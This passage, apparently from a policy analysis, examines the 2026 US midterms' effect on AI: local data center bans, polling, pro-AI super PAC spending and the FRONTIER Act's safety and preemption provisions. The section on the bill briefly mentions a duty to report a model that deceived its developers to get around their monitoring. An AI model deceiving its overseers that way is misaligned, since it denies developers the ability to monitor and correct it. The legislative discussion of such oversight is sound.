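The industry usually replies that data centers can pay for their own power. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, Smartland Energy proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant that would sell electricity directly to a data center next door. This could protect other customers from the cost of new power lines, but the neighbors would live beside a gas plant as well as a data center. Smartland also stressed that it would not build, own or run the data center, so residents could not know who would. The city's voters approved a ban.

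Other objections concern the site itself. Swartz worried about noise because Harwood's elementary school is about a mile from the data center. Cooling systems can use large amounts of water, and Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 500,000 gallons a day. Angela Huffman, a farmer near Upper Sandusky who runs the group Farm Action, worried about losing farmland, and two Ohio townships adopted zoning rules to protect theirs. Mahoney also connects the votes to a longer-running dispute over pollution in Black neighborhoods, including the campaign against Elon Musk's xAI site in Memphis.

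Supporters reply that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue and that people exaggerate the noise and the effect on electricity rates, according to Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*. Companies plan to invest up to $40 billion in AI infrastructure in Ohio by 2030. But most data center jobs end when construction does, because a finished data center needs relatively few staff.

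Tax revenue is probably the industry's best argument to a small town, since a data center's expensive equipment can bring in a lot of property tax without adding students to local schools. Tax breaks weaken that argument because the town gives up some of the money in advance. Perry's voters were open to the revenue but wanted it guaranteed. In the spring, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by 66 percent to 34 that the city must ask them before creating a large tax district, which uses a development's future taxes to pay for its costs.

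Distrust makes all of these promises less persuasive. Nick Phillips, an executive at Applied Digital, told Rogelberg that the company holds town halls and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires. Even if that is true, meetings do less to build trust if local officials have already signed agreements to keep the project secret. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centers by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta data center the year before.

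### The governors' races

Governors can influence data center construction across whole states, not just in the small places covered by the ballot measures. In 12 states, the candidate for governor who won or was leading after election day had called for a pause on data center development, according to The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry*. These candidates included the Democrats who won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio.

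Texas was the most important of these for the industry. Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state legislator who called for a moratorium, defeated Greg Abbott, the Republican governor since 2015. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms, a former mayor of Atlanta, won an open seat. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported that technology analysts expected Democratic victories in such races to slow construction.

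Neither victory proves that data centers changed many votes. Trump carried Texas by nearly 14 points in 2024 and Georgia by about two. The national shift toward the Democrats since then was larger than either margin, so a Democrat could have won either state without mentioning data centers. The results do suggest that calling for a moratorium was not a serious handicap, even in business-friendly Texas.

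#### How much construction is at risk

Before the election, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated how much data center construction the new governors could affect. Its report, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts of capacity due in 2027 across the 20 leading states was already under construction. Projects due in 2028 were more at risk, because most of the 62.2 gigawatts expected nationwide that year had not been started. Thirteen states accounted for 43.5 gigawatts of the 2028 total, and ten of those states were electing governors. SemiAnalysis considered a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk.

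The 43.5 gigawatts is the amount planned in those states, not a forecast of losses. Some of the new governors did not call for a pause, and those who did cannot impose a lasting one alone. Democrats won the Texas House but not the Texas Senate, so Hinojosa would need Republican votes to pass a moratorium. A governor can still slow projects by appointing state agency officials and vetoing tax breaks.

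*Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a Politico analysis that concluded the results would probably make data centers more expensive rather than stop them. Companies could also move projects to states with fewer restrictions. That would be harder if Congress acted, and on November 11 Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium.

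### Data centers and rules on AI models

None of the 41 measures covered what AI developers should have to do before releasing a model, whether they should report dangerous incidents, or who should be liable for harm. Most of the complaints would apply equally to a data center used to stream films. A resident can vote against a data center because of its noise without having an opinion on AI safety. Supporters of strict rules on models may not object to the buildings; Alex Bores, for example, did not support a data center moratorium.

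The places that voted were also unusual. Many had a proposed project, residents angry enough to organize against it and a legal way to force a vote. Towns that were content with their data centers had little reason to hold one. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge rezoning for a $6 billion data center and filed 1,529. About 80 percent of voters then rejected the rezoning. Opponents elsewhere failed to force a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives were not subject to a referendum, and in Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed.

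This selection probably makes the 40–1 record look more decisive than the result would be if every American town voted. But it can't fully explain the record, since seven advisory questions asked voters to support data centers and all seven lost. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). That is close to the vote share against data centers in the local contests, and the poll covered the whole state.

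The local votes are therefore good evidence that many Americans will reject a data center when they have the choice, even at the cost of tax revenue, but weak evidence about support for laws on AI models. Some voters may have used the only AI question on their ballot to express a broader fear of the technology, and the vote counts don't distinguish them from people worried about their water.

Trump's executive order called for a preemption bill that would spare most state rules on data centers. If Congress passed such a bill, it could cancel California's and New York's requirements for frontier AI developers while leaving Monterey Park free to keep data centers out.

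## Whether AI, or AI money, changed votes

After the election, commentators argued that anger about AI had changed votes, that the industry's campaign money had failed, and that the money had hurt the candidates its donors supported. These claims need different evidence. Voters could have turned against Republicans over data centers without knowing who paid for any advertisement, and a candidate can lose despite the spending without the spending having reduced the candidate's vote. All three claims are hard to test because the national swing to the Democrats defeated many Republicans who had nothing to do with AI money.

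### What voters told pollsters

Poll results seem to differ widely on whether AI was a voting issue. In a New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote, while 22 percent named the economy, the top answer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). But in an exit poll, 56 percent of voters said data centers were a major factor in their vote for Congress, according to a Time article that Mathis quoted. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives the answer more fully as "either crucial or a major factor".

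| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published October 23 | The most important issue in deciding your vote (open question) | Under 0.5% named AI or data centers |
| New York Times/Siena in battleground states, published early October | The same | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, late October | The most important problem facing the US today | 3% chose AI |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers |
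| Exit polls, November 3 | How much AI data centers mattered in your vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

Both results can be true because the polls asked different questions. The October polls asked each voter for a single top issue, while the exit polls let voters say that data centers mattered along with prices, health care and the war in Iran. A voter who cared most about the economy and blamed a data center for a higher power bill would be counted in the 56 percent but not in the 0.5 percent.

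The polls also worded their questions differently. In the New York Times/Siena poll, voters had to think of AI without a prompt. Exit pollsters mentioned data centers by name, and people who dislike something will often agree that it mattered when asked about it directly. The exit poll figure therefore probably overstates the issue's influence, while the open question misses everyone who considered it their second or third most important issue.

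Reason argued that even the low figures showed how important data centers had become. Voters mainly worried that data centers would raise electricity prices, and more people in the NBC poll chose the cost of living than any other issue, so some of the answers about prices probably reflected anger about data centers. That is plausible, but those answers probably also reflected anger about rents, tariffs and gasoline, so the argument doesn't show how much data centers added.

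Hashim and colleagues found it remarkable that AI ranked above crime, gun policies and racism in the battleground poll, and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos one. But rankings that far down the list are unreliable. In a poll of 2,000 people, 1 percent is 20 people, so a few different answers could move an issue several places.

Polls agreed much more closely on whether people wanted a data center nearby. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* reported that in July, 63 percent of voters opposed one in or near their community and 27 percent supported it. Opposition had risen 21 points since an earlier poll. In August, a University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults found 65 percent opposed, including 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans. Asked to explain their opposition, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15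 percent their quality of life, the researchers wrote in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

### From opinion to votes

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, and concluded that the opposition had benefited Democratic candidates. But exit polls would show most opponents voting for Democrats even if data centers had not changed any votes, because Democrats were more likely to dislike them in the first place. Suppose that 57 of every 100 voters chose Democrats and 43 chose Republicans, roughly the national result. At the rates in the Massachusetts survey, about 43 of the 57 Democratic voters and 22 of the 43 Republican voters would oppose a local data center, so two-thirds of the opponents would be Democratic voters without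 anyone having switched.

CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so for most of them the issue did not outweigh their party.

A voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes. Roughly estimated, if every voter who named AI as the top issue had switched to the Democrats, the margin would have moved by less than one point. Voters for whom AI was a secondary concern could have added more. If data centers changed the vote of one in 50 of the people who called them a crucial or major factor, they moved the margin by about two points.

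An effect of that size would explain little of the 16- or 17-point national swing but could decide a close race. Jake Johnson won his Minnesota district by 317 votes, and a billboard for him in Pine Island read "We need lower prices, not data centers." His opposition to data centers could easily have won him that many votes, as could almost anything else he campaigned on. Public First's Brad Carson argued more generally that small groups of committed voters matter, saying that politics is "about stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compared AI with gun safety and abortion, which have never been top-five issues for most voters but can still swing elections.

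The timing suggests that most of the Democrats' advantage came from other causes. They already led by 11 points nationally in Emerson's July poll, before most of the autumn advertising, and they won by about 14. Anger about data centers could have contributed to the July lead, since opposition to them had risen sharply by then.

#### What campaigns thought

Campaigns clearly thought the issue was useful. Tech Oversight found advertisements on what it calls tech accountability in 136 races for Congress or governor. Democrats ran them in 125 of those races and Republicans in 28. The ads appeared in 86 percent of the Senate races and all of the governor's races that the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rated as toss-ups. Tech Oversight argues that because campaigns test their messages carefully before paying to broadcast them, the decision by so many to run these ads is strong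 evidence that the message works.

The count covers more than AI. Tech Oversight searched for phrases such as "surveillance" and "kids online" as well as "data center", and it included a race if it found even one matching advertisement. By some estimates, campaigns and groups spent $60 million on these advertisements, or about $440,000 per race. Tech Oversight may have missed some advertisements because it did not monitor streaming television. A Washington Post analysis that Hashim and colleagues cited ranked technology and AI sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy.

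But according to Reason, the New York Post reported the day before the election that campaign operatives in both parties thought attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters. After the election, Dave Vorland compared advertising data with the results and found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't.

Reason suggested that the message had stopped distinguishing the candidates because nearly all of them had turned against data centers. Some evidence supports this. Brookings noted in August that candidates in both parties were running advertisements against data centers, and a super PAC aligned with Trump attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers. Vorland's result could also reflect where Democrats used the message. If they used it most in difficult districts, the candidates who used it would do worse on average even if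 the advertisements helped them.

With tech advertisements in almost every toss-up race, there were also very few similar races without them to use for comparison.

### Separating AI from the national swing

Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats by the day after the vote, 13 of them boosters.

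The 87 percent figure is informative only when compared with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 87 percent, supporting AI made no difference. Newsweek's scores suggest that the share was high at least on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The two parties' averages were close on the other four subjects Newsweek scored, including safety and regulation.

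Several of the 13 would probably have lost whatever their views on AI. In 2024, Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa won by about 800 votes, and Gabe Evans of Colorado and Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania each won by less than two points. A national shift of 16 points was far more than enough to defeat all four.

In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* nevertheless attributes the defeats of Mackenzie and Bresnahan partly to their support for AI and data centers. Its writers work for Make the Road Action, a group that canvassed in the state, and more than 77 percent of the voters they surveyed in northeastern Pennsylvania were worried about the growth of data centers. The survey is useful evidence of voters' concerns, but it doesn't explain how they voted.

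#### How to check

A better method is to compare candidates who had AI money behind them with similar candidates who did not. Researchers could take races that forecasters rated alike before the money arrived and measure how far each moved from its 2024 presidential result. The average shift in the funded races minus the average shift in the unfunded ones would be a first estimate of the money's effect. It would still need adjusting for incumbency, candidate quality and the money on the other side.

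None of the tallies by Newsweek, In These Times and Fortune makes that comparison. White comes closest by separating safe races from competitive ones. This removes the easy wins but doesn't account for the national swing.

The Senate races allow a rough comparison. Darline Graham in South Carolina and Jon Husted in Ohio both had a great deal of technology money behind them, and their opponents attacked both over data centers. Graham did worse than expected from the national swing alone, while Husted did better. Republicans also lost Senate seats in Texas, Kansas, Iowa, Maine and Alaska, where Leading the Future spent far less than in South Carolina or nothing at all.

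Leading the Future entered only three of the competitive races on White's list, too few for even a careful study to detect an effect of one or two points in either direction. If individual results are typically about five points above or below the national shift, the average of three races could by chance differ from it by nearly six points.

Contests between candidates of the same party avoid the problem of the national swing, but their results are mixed. Alex Bores lost after the industry attacked him, though he had more money behind him than against him. Valerie Foushee and Jesse Jackson Jr. both had AI money, but only Foushee won. In California, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat whom In These Times describes as friendly to the technology industry, lost to a progressive in what Punchbowl News called an "AI proxy battle". Gomez's defeat fits the claim of an AI backlash better than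 most Republican losses do, because a Democratic wave cannot explain it.

### What research says about political advertising

Political scientists have generally found that advertising persuades few people in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare them with voters it didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman concluded that the best estimate of the average effect on general election votes was zero. Contact sometimes changed opinions months before an election, but the change had faded by election day.

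They explain this by saying that most voters go by the party label on the ballot. The experiments did find persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, which lack that label. Most of the studies tested mail, phone calls and visits, so they provide less evidence about television and online video, where super PACs spend most of their money.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested advertisements more directly in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*. They ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign, showing some of them campaign advertisements and others an unrelated commercial. On average, an advertisement changed people's intended vote by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect was similar for attacks and positive messages, and for advertisements from candidates and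 outside groups.

Small effects can still add up, especially for candidates whom few people know. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that advertising had much larger effects in races below the presidency. The effects came from advertising more than the opponent, so equal spending by both candidates would mostly cancel out.

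This research supports the AI networks' preference for primaries and little-known candidates, and makes it more plausible that late spending decided Foushee's narrow win.

Graham's defeat is unsurprising given the same research, because voters could see her party on the ballot and the race had plenty of other advertising. She lost by more than four points. If Leading the Future's $5 million gained her a full point, she would have lost by more than five without it.

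### Whether the industry's money failed

Many commentators thought AI or AI money had changed votes. Chow wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their spending into victories. WIRED judged, in an article that Stan cited, that Leading the Future had not really affected the midterms. Politico technology reporter Calder McHugh discussed what the results meant for the industry in a WNYC radio interview, *How Big Tech Lost the Midterms*.

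WIRED's verdict is easier to defend than the claim that voters defeated the industry. The network spent little on the general election, and most of that in safe seats, so it couldn't have changed many results. Its losses in the few competitive races it entered are therefore weak evidence that AI money no longer works.

White goes further and concludes that voters were rejecting technology money. She had been unsure of this after the cryptocurrency industry's expensive defeats in the Illinois primaries, because the industry might only have attacked strong candidates. She thinks the November results are clearer because the industry lost most of its competitive races. But the losers in those races were Republicans in a Democratic year, which makes the November results less clear than the primaries. White has better support for her argument that the industry's power depended largely on politicians'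 fear of it, and that the defeats reduced that fear.

Whether the money failed also depends on what its donors wanted. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Matt Sledge suggested that the networks might have supported people in safe seats "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress". He pointed out that a few members who can stop regulation may be as valuable as members who can pass a law. If that was the aim, nobody can judge the spending until Congress votes on an AI bill.

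Before the election, industry groups began arguing that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups wanted credit for victories that had other causes, according to Hashim and colleagues. The second claim is largely right about November. The first claim helps the industry, because if AI changed no votes, no one lost a seat for supporting it. But that claim is harder to reconcile with Republicans' behavior, including their leaked memo about Husted and their attacks on Democrats over data centers.

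Some analysts who favor regulation were also cautious. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Massachusetts researchers wrote only that Republicans' links with an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses, although their article's headline stated as fact that the backlash had helped Democrats.

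NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. The figure comes from a Hart Research exit poll publicized by Climate Power, an advocacy group. The lead suggests that the issue favored Democrats, but a party that wins the national vote by 14 points will probably lead on many issues, including some that changed no votes.

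### Whether it backfired

AI money backfires if it loses a candidate more votes than it wins. That can happen if opponents make the donors an issue. For example, a super PAC pays for an advertisement about immigration or taxes, and the candidate's opponent replies that AI billionaires are trying to buy the seat. The advertisement may persuade a few voters, but the reply gives others a reason to distrust a candidate they might have supported.

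Candidates had good reason to attack their opponents' AI donors, since a majority of likely voters in the Guardrails Alliance poll said that support from an AI super PAC would count against a candidate. Such attacks helped the opponents of Graham and of Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. In Texas, James Talarico ran an advertisement about the technology industry's donations to Ken Paxton.

Talarico won, and so did Graham's and Buckhout's opponents. But Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat after an advertisement attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Many of the advertisements Tech Oversight found did not concern AI super PACs, so not all of its 136 races are examples of backfire. The most common theme was that technology companies and data centers raised the cost of living or profited from corruption in Washington.

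Experiments offer some support for part of the argument. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that an attack advertisement by an unfamiliar group became less persuasive when people learned who had paid for it. That would make the donors' money less useful, but it would backfire only if the publicity about the donors outweighed whatever persuasion remained.

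#### Money for candidates in trouble

The main rival explanation is that donors often give to candidates who are already in danger of losing. Gary Jacobson described this problem in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978). Members of Congress who spent more on reelection tended to do worse because they raised and spent more when they faced a serious challenge, not because their advertisements turned voters against them.

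Graham's race fits this explanation well. Leading the Future added money in the last days, when her seat was clearly in danger. Her weakness as a candidate could have caused both the added money and her defeat.

The In These Times figures on Palantir have the same problem. The magazine reports that about half of the incumbents who took money from the company lost, as did six of the eight largest recipients of money from its executives. Susan Collins of Maine, whom it names as Palantir's top recipient in Congress, was a Republican in a state that Democrats usually win in presidential elections, so she was vulnerable whoever her donors were. To show that the money hurt, one would have to check whether equally vulnerable members who refused it won more often.

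Safe seats could provide a cleaner test, because donors there aren't responding to a candidate's struggles. If candidates in safe seats who were backed by AI money won by smaller margins than similar candidates without it, that would suggest the money lost them votes. The effect might be too small to detect, though, because few voters in a safe district hear about a super PAC's spending. The opposing candidate rarely has enough money to tell them.

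In These Times also writes that Leading the Future pulled back shortly before the election because it feared its support would hurt candidates. Sledge's sources gave a similar explanation for both networks' small autumn budgets. If this explanation is right, the people who knew the campaign best took the risk seriously, though they could measure it no better than outsiders.

#### What the money cost its donors

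The evidence that the money hurt the donors' reputations and helped their opponents raise funds is much stronger than the evidence that it lost votes for the candidates they backed. Both the attack on Bores and Leading the Future's early wealth drew donors to the other side.

Sam Altman said in early October that AI money in politics was not working, which Charles (2026) treated as an admission of failure in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. Altman's company is closely associated with Leading the Future, so his criticism carries more weight than an opponent's would. But he had a reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign, and he spoke a month before the general election, so he could not have been judging the November results.

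A few days earlier, Greg Brockman had told OpenAI employees that he was dropping his second $25 million gift to Leading the Future. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the matter "so much of a distraction". The gift would have equaled a third of what the network's four main donors had already given. He withdrew it a month before the November results were known.

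## What the results mean for federal AI law

When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, Democrats will decide which AI bills come to a vote, but they can't make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats have 56 seats, and Trump can veto anything that passes. The main bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would put safety duties on the largest AI developers and override some state laws. Many Democrats objected before the election to giving up state laws in exchange for federal safety duties, and they now have less reason to accept it.

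### What a majority controls

The majority party chairs every committee, and the chair largely decides which bills get a hearing. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, who led the fight against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking to chair the House Science Committee.

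Committees can also investigate. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security and about AI tools that had acted in ways their designers did not intend, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). They could not compel answers while in the minority, but from January they can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that the party will issue many subpoenas, Newton reported.

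The Senate majority can also reject Trump's nominees, since confirmation takes a simple majority. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) expects this power to give Democrats some influence over how federal agencies behave.

### The votes a law needs

| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
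| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30, or as few as 28 after the Louisiana runoffs |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A bill could pass the House without any Republican votes even if as many as 42 Democrats opposed it. In the Senate, a bill would need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who opposed it.

The 60-vote rule also protects state AI laws. Republicans had 53 senators before the election, so a preemption bill with full Republican support needed seven Democrats. With 44, they will need 16, and Democratic leaders would first have to bring the bill to the floor.

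Reconciliation would let Democrats avoid the 60-vote rule, but the Byrd Rule keeps most regulation out of reconciliation bills, and the president can still veto them. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, suggested adding AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which may work better. Presidents don't like to veto the annual defense bill, for example, over one section. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it left in place a law that shields websites from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him.

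### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of a broader plan, the Great American AI Act, which the same six members released as a 269-page draft in June. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

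The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold that California and New York use. The bill sorts these companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Larger companies have all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional ones.

| Company | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
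|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Large developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from models it uses internally |
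| Very large developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The revenue threshold for large developers is much lower than the $500 million a year in the California and New York laws. A company with billions in investment but few customers would count as large with revenue of only about $17 million a year. A laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from most of the duties.

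The bill covers nearly the same catastrophic risks as the state laws, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage. Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around their monitoring, if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

#### Judging whether a safety plan is good enough

The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness as New York's law, because it mainly checks whether the company followed its own plan. For very large developers, licensed evaluators would also judge the plan itself, along with the company's monitoring and protections. They would report at least every six months and have access to staff and unredacted records.

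These evaluators would apply an unusual standard, under which a company's protections are adequate if, with them in place, a model's expected benefits exceed its expected catastrophic harm. Both are very hard to estimate. A developer that expects its model to cure major diseases could argue that a fairly high risk of disaster is acceptable.

The evaluators can recommend corrections, and the company has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or plans to do. But the bill doesn't directly require the company to make them. The evaluators can go further only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and then they must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

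#### Emergency orders and fines

The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the secretary can issue it without warning if the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after again finding an imminent risk. The company can demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, but it generally can't go to court until the order is final.

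Violating an emergency order could cost a company $10 million a day, and people who do so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison. Most other violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day. A company that ignored a duty for a month could owe $30 million, while California caps its fines at $1 million per violation.

All of this depends on an administration willing to use the powers, and the midterms did not change who runs the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary, without a Senate vote, to write the rules and license the evaluators. State attorneys general could also sue companies, but their cases would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. An administration friendly to a company might use that provision to take over a case and settle it on easy terms.

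The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, equally capable models could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### How far it overrides state law

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban has no end date. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own agencies.

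The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the sponsors had in mind. States could still dispute the word "new" in court by arguing that a law already in force imposes nothing new. Some provisions would probably survive anyway. For example, California's protection for employees who report dangers doesn't clearly fall into any of the three areas.

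The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By July the sponsors had limited preemption to the three areas but made it permanent. The change is better for states that want to regulate something else, such as liability, but worse for states that would have waited three years to write stricter disclosure rules.

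Trahan has since praised the state laws that her bill would partly override. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, warned that Republican attempts at preemption would have erased the laws in California and New York, as well as Illinois's requirement for yearly audits of frontier AI companies, the first in the country. Her two positions are compatible if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state ones. The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly audit, for example, but it would prevent states from later requiring stricter ones.

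### The stronger Democratic proposals

Trahan is already rewriting the bill, partly because of the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies and make developers report near misses. It would also let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer has not done enough about catastrophic risk. That would address the main weakness of the July text, which lets a company decline an evaluator's advice and allows the government to step in only when disaster is imminent.

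Other Democrats have gone in several directions:

- Cantwell published a framework in October that calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by both the government and independent experts. It does not discuss preemption.
- Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California described a bill that would create a federal agency to set standards and give the government an "emergency switch" to shut models down.
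- Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI developers.
- Trahan has a separate bill on liability, meant to make clear that companies are responsible when their AI systems cause harm.
- Bernie Sanders and Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is aimed at AI far more capable than people. Hashim and Irwin called it a radical position that was nevertheless gaining support.

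An independent agency would partly address the worry about the Commerce Department, since in principle the president has less control over such agencies, but it would take longer to set up. The liability bill depends less on the administration because courts could enforce it, though courts usually act after someone has been hurt.

### Divisions within each party

Beyer and Jacobs said they disliked the FRONTIER Act because of preemption, and Hashim and Irwin reported that many Democrats considered it a nonstarter for that reason. Party leaders also resented Trahan for bypassing them. The House Democratic Commission on AI had come out against the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

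Some of that opposition was about timing. Hashim wrote in June, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a success before the midterms. That reason no longer applies after the November 3 election, but the objection to preemption remains, and Democrats can now hold out for better terms.

The party also has members whom Leading the Future supported, such as Jared Moskowitz of Florida. Lofgren wants rules that also encourage innovation, a more cautious aim than Casar's. House leaders have 42 votes to spare, so they could lose most of the industry's allies and still pass a strict bill, but Senate leaders don't have that margin.

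Republicans are also divided. Trump opposes mandatory rules, but Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee until January, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act and said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was reportedly working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though in early October they seemed far from a deal.

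Other Republicans have resisted preemption. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium, and Josh Hawley wants a national pause on data centers. This complicates the search for four Republican senators. A senator who wants one national rulebook may accept safety rules only if preemption comes with them. A senator who cares about states' rights may refuse any bill that includes preemption, and might not want strict federal rules either.

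Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, wrote in response to Cantwell's framework that there would be no compromise until she got serious about preempting state laws on frontier models. That may be a negotiating position, but if enough Republican senators agree with him, Democrats will have to choose between a federal law with some preemption and no federal law.

### The weeks since the election

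Before the election, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress meets, to pass an AI bill on their own terms. Hashim and Irwin predicted that none of the existing proposals would pass in 2026. The FRONTIER Act expires when the old Congress ends. Trahan was still revising it on December 1, so she probably doesn't expect the July version to become law before then.

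Two days after the election, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers would be one of his priorities. That may be an easier subject for a first bill than frontier models, because voters complain about it more and Republicans such as Husted had already proposed similar measures. By December 4, Democrats were also planning how to prevent AI's worst harms, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

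Trump gave little sign of changing his position. On November 6 he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" through AI. His administration has taken some interest in AI's risks. In the spring he signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and in October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Democratic bills would make such reviews compulsory, which Trump has repeatedly refused to do.

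The companies' positions had begun to change before November. OpenAI already supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, and Hashim expects other companies to soften their opposition because they don't want to anger Congress or a possible Democratic president in 2029. Technology shares fell sharply on November 5, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted that the industry's huge spending would pay off.

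### What forecasters expect

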